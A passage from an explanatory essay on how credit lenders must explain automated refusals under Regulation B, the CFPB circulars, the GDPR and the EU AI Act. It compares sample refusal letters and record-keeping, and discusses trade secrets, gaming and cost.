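These methods work for a scoring table that assigns separate points to each factor, but many newer models combine factors in ways that are hard to separate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, addressed this problem in two circulars.

The first, from May 2022, says that a lender cannot use the complexity of its model to excuse a missing or vague reason. If the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal, it cannot lawfully use that model for the decision. The circular notes that some lenders rely on explanation methods that approximate a model after the fact. They must be able to validate these approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This condition is hard to meet because equally correct attribution methods can rank the same applicant's reasons differently.

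The second circular, from September 2023, concerns the CFPB's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons. A lender must not tick the closest match if its actual reason is different or more specific. For example, if a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

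It is uncertain how far the circulars still represent the CFPB's position. They are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the law, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. A lender would still be unwise to rely on this uncertainty, because the act and Regulation B require specific and accurate principal reasons, with no exception for complex models. The circulars mostly explained how these requirements apply to newer technology. Applicants can also sue under the act, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the bureau's priorities.

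### A generic notice and a specific one

The hypothetical lender could write to the refused applicant in several ways. Because these letters are invented, the assessments below are judgments about how the rules would probably apply.

| Letter to the applicant | Regulation B | GDPR after Dun & Bradstreet |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending criteria." | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| "Missed payments. Level of existing debt." | Adequate if these were the principal reasons | Probably inadequate, because it does not say how the lender used her data |
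| "We used your income, debts and payment history. You missed two payments last year and have high debts. Our software estimated an 11 percent risk of default, and it refuses anyone above 10 percent. With lower debts or no missed payments, the estimate would have been 7 percent and we would have approved you." | Adequate if these were the principal reasons | Probably adequate |

The first letter gives the applicant nothing to check. The second lets her look for errors in her credit file and will be enough for many people. The third also shows her what would have changed the result, without revealing the model's formula, and still takes only a minute to read.

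The letter's accuracy depends on the lender having tested those changes on version 3. A lender that took the reasons from a standard list, or had a language model guess them from the application form, could produce an equally convincing letter that was wrong. CK's case shows why this matters, because an account of her good score could not explain why the operator had refused her.

### What the lender's records could supply

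When it writes the letter, the lender can draw on the model card, the risk file it keeps under a framework such as the NIST AI RMF, and the decision record.

| What the law asks for | Model card | Risk file | Decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of her data the lender used (GDPR) | Types of input only | Types of input only | Her actual inputs |
| How the lender used them (GDPR) | Type of model, and perhaps the threshold | General influence of each input | Her estimate and the threshold, but not each input's effect |
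| The system's role in the procedure (Article 86) | Intended use | When a loan officer reviews a case | Whether an officer reviewed hers |
| Main elements of the decision (Article 86) | None | None | Inputs, estimate, threshold and any officer's note |
| Specific principal reasons (Regulation B) | None | Perhaps the method for choosing reasons | The facts needed to work them out |

A model card alone would meet none of these standards. The risk file would help, especially under Article 86, because it describes the procedure around the model. Under the 2022 circular, lenders are also expected to have evidence that their method of choosing reasons is accurate, and the risk file could hold that evidence.

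The lender must keep the model as well as a complete decision record, because writing the third letter requires running version 3 again with different inputs. Regulation B requires lenders to keep applications and the recorded information they used to evaluate them, generally for 25 months after telling a consumer the result. It does not mention keeping the model. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027.

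None of the standards clearly requires the lender to explain why it chose version 3 over an equally accurate model that would have approved her. The GDPR standard concerns the procedure the lender "actually applied", and Regulation B concerns the actual reasons for the refusal. Lawyers might challenge the choice of model under discrimination law, but they would need evidence about groups of applicants.

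### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Lenders reasonably worry that explanations could reveal their models. One letter discloses very little, but a competitor could collect thousands. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs showed in 2020 that someone with enough counterfactual explanations can build a close copy of the model that produced them. This risk is a stronger argument against an online tool that answers unlimited queries than against sending one letter to each refused applicant.

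The CJEU lets an authority or court see the disputed information first, which protects real secrets without leaving the company to judge its own claim. But this process is slow. CK had to go through the data protection authority, two Austrian courts and the CJEU to establish what explanation she was owed over a €10 contract. Few people would persist that long, so a company with a weak secrecy claim may still avoid disclosure.

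In 2025, SCHUFA announced a new score that uses twelve criteria and lets consumers see how many points they get for each. This suggests that secrecy is not essential to running a credit agency, although lenders can still combine the score with their own private models.

The risk that people will game the system is a weak objection to giving reasons such as missed payments, as it was to publishing the points table. It is a stronger objection for fraud checks, where a criminal could learn from a precise reason which false detail to change. The balancing that the CJEU requires can allow firms to withhold such details, but the US duty to give specific principal reasons is less flexible.

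The cost of giving reasons depends largely on which model the lender chooses. With a points table, the lender can produce the reasons automatically at almost no cost. With version 3, it has to build and validate an explanation method, store old versions and train staff to answer questions. A small bank that bought its model may also have to pay the vendor for help. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) notes scholars' doubts about whether such rights work in practice, partly because complex models are hard to explain in terms people understand. But US lenders have sent out specific reasons for about fifty years while making heavy use of credit scores, so the basic duty is affordable. If a more complex model makes explanations expensive, it seems fair for the lender to pay, since it benefits from the model's accuracy.

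The EU may reduce this burden. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to, among other changes, let companies refuse access requests that they can show to be abusive. Kowalski reports that the European Parliament was still considering the proposal in August 2026. A narrow version of that rule would do little harm to applicants like CK, since checking why a company refused them is an ordinary use of the right, but a broad version could give companies another ground for delay.
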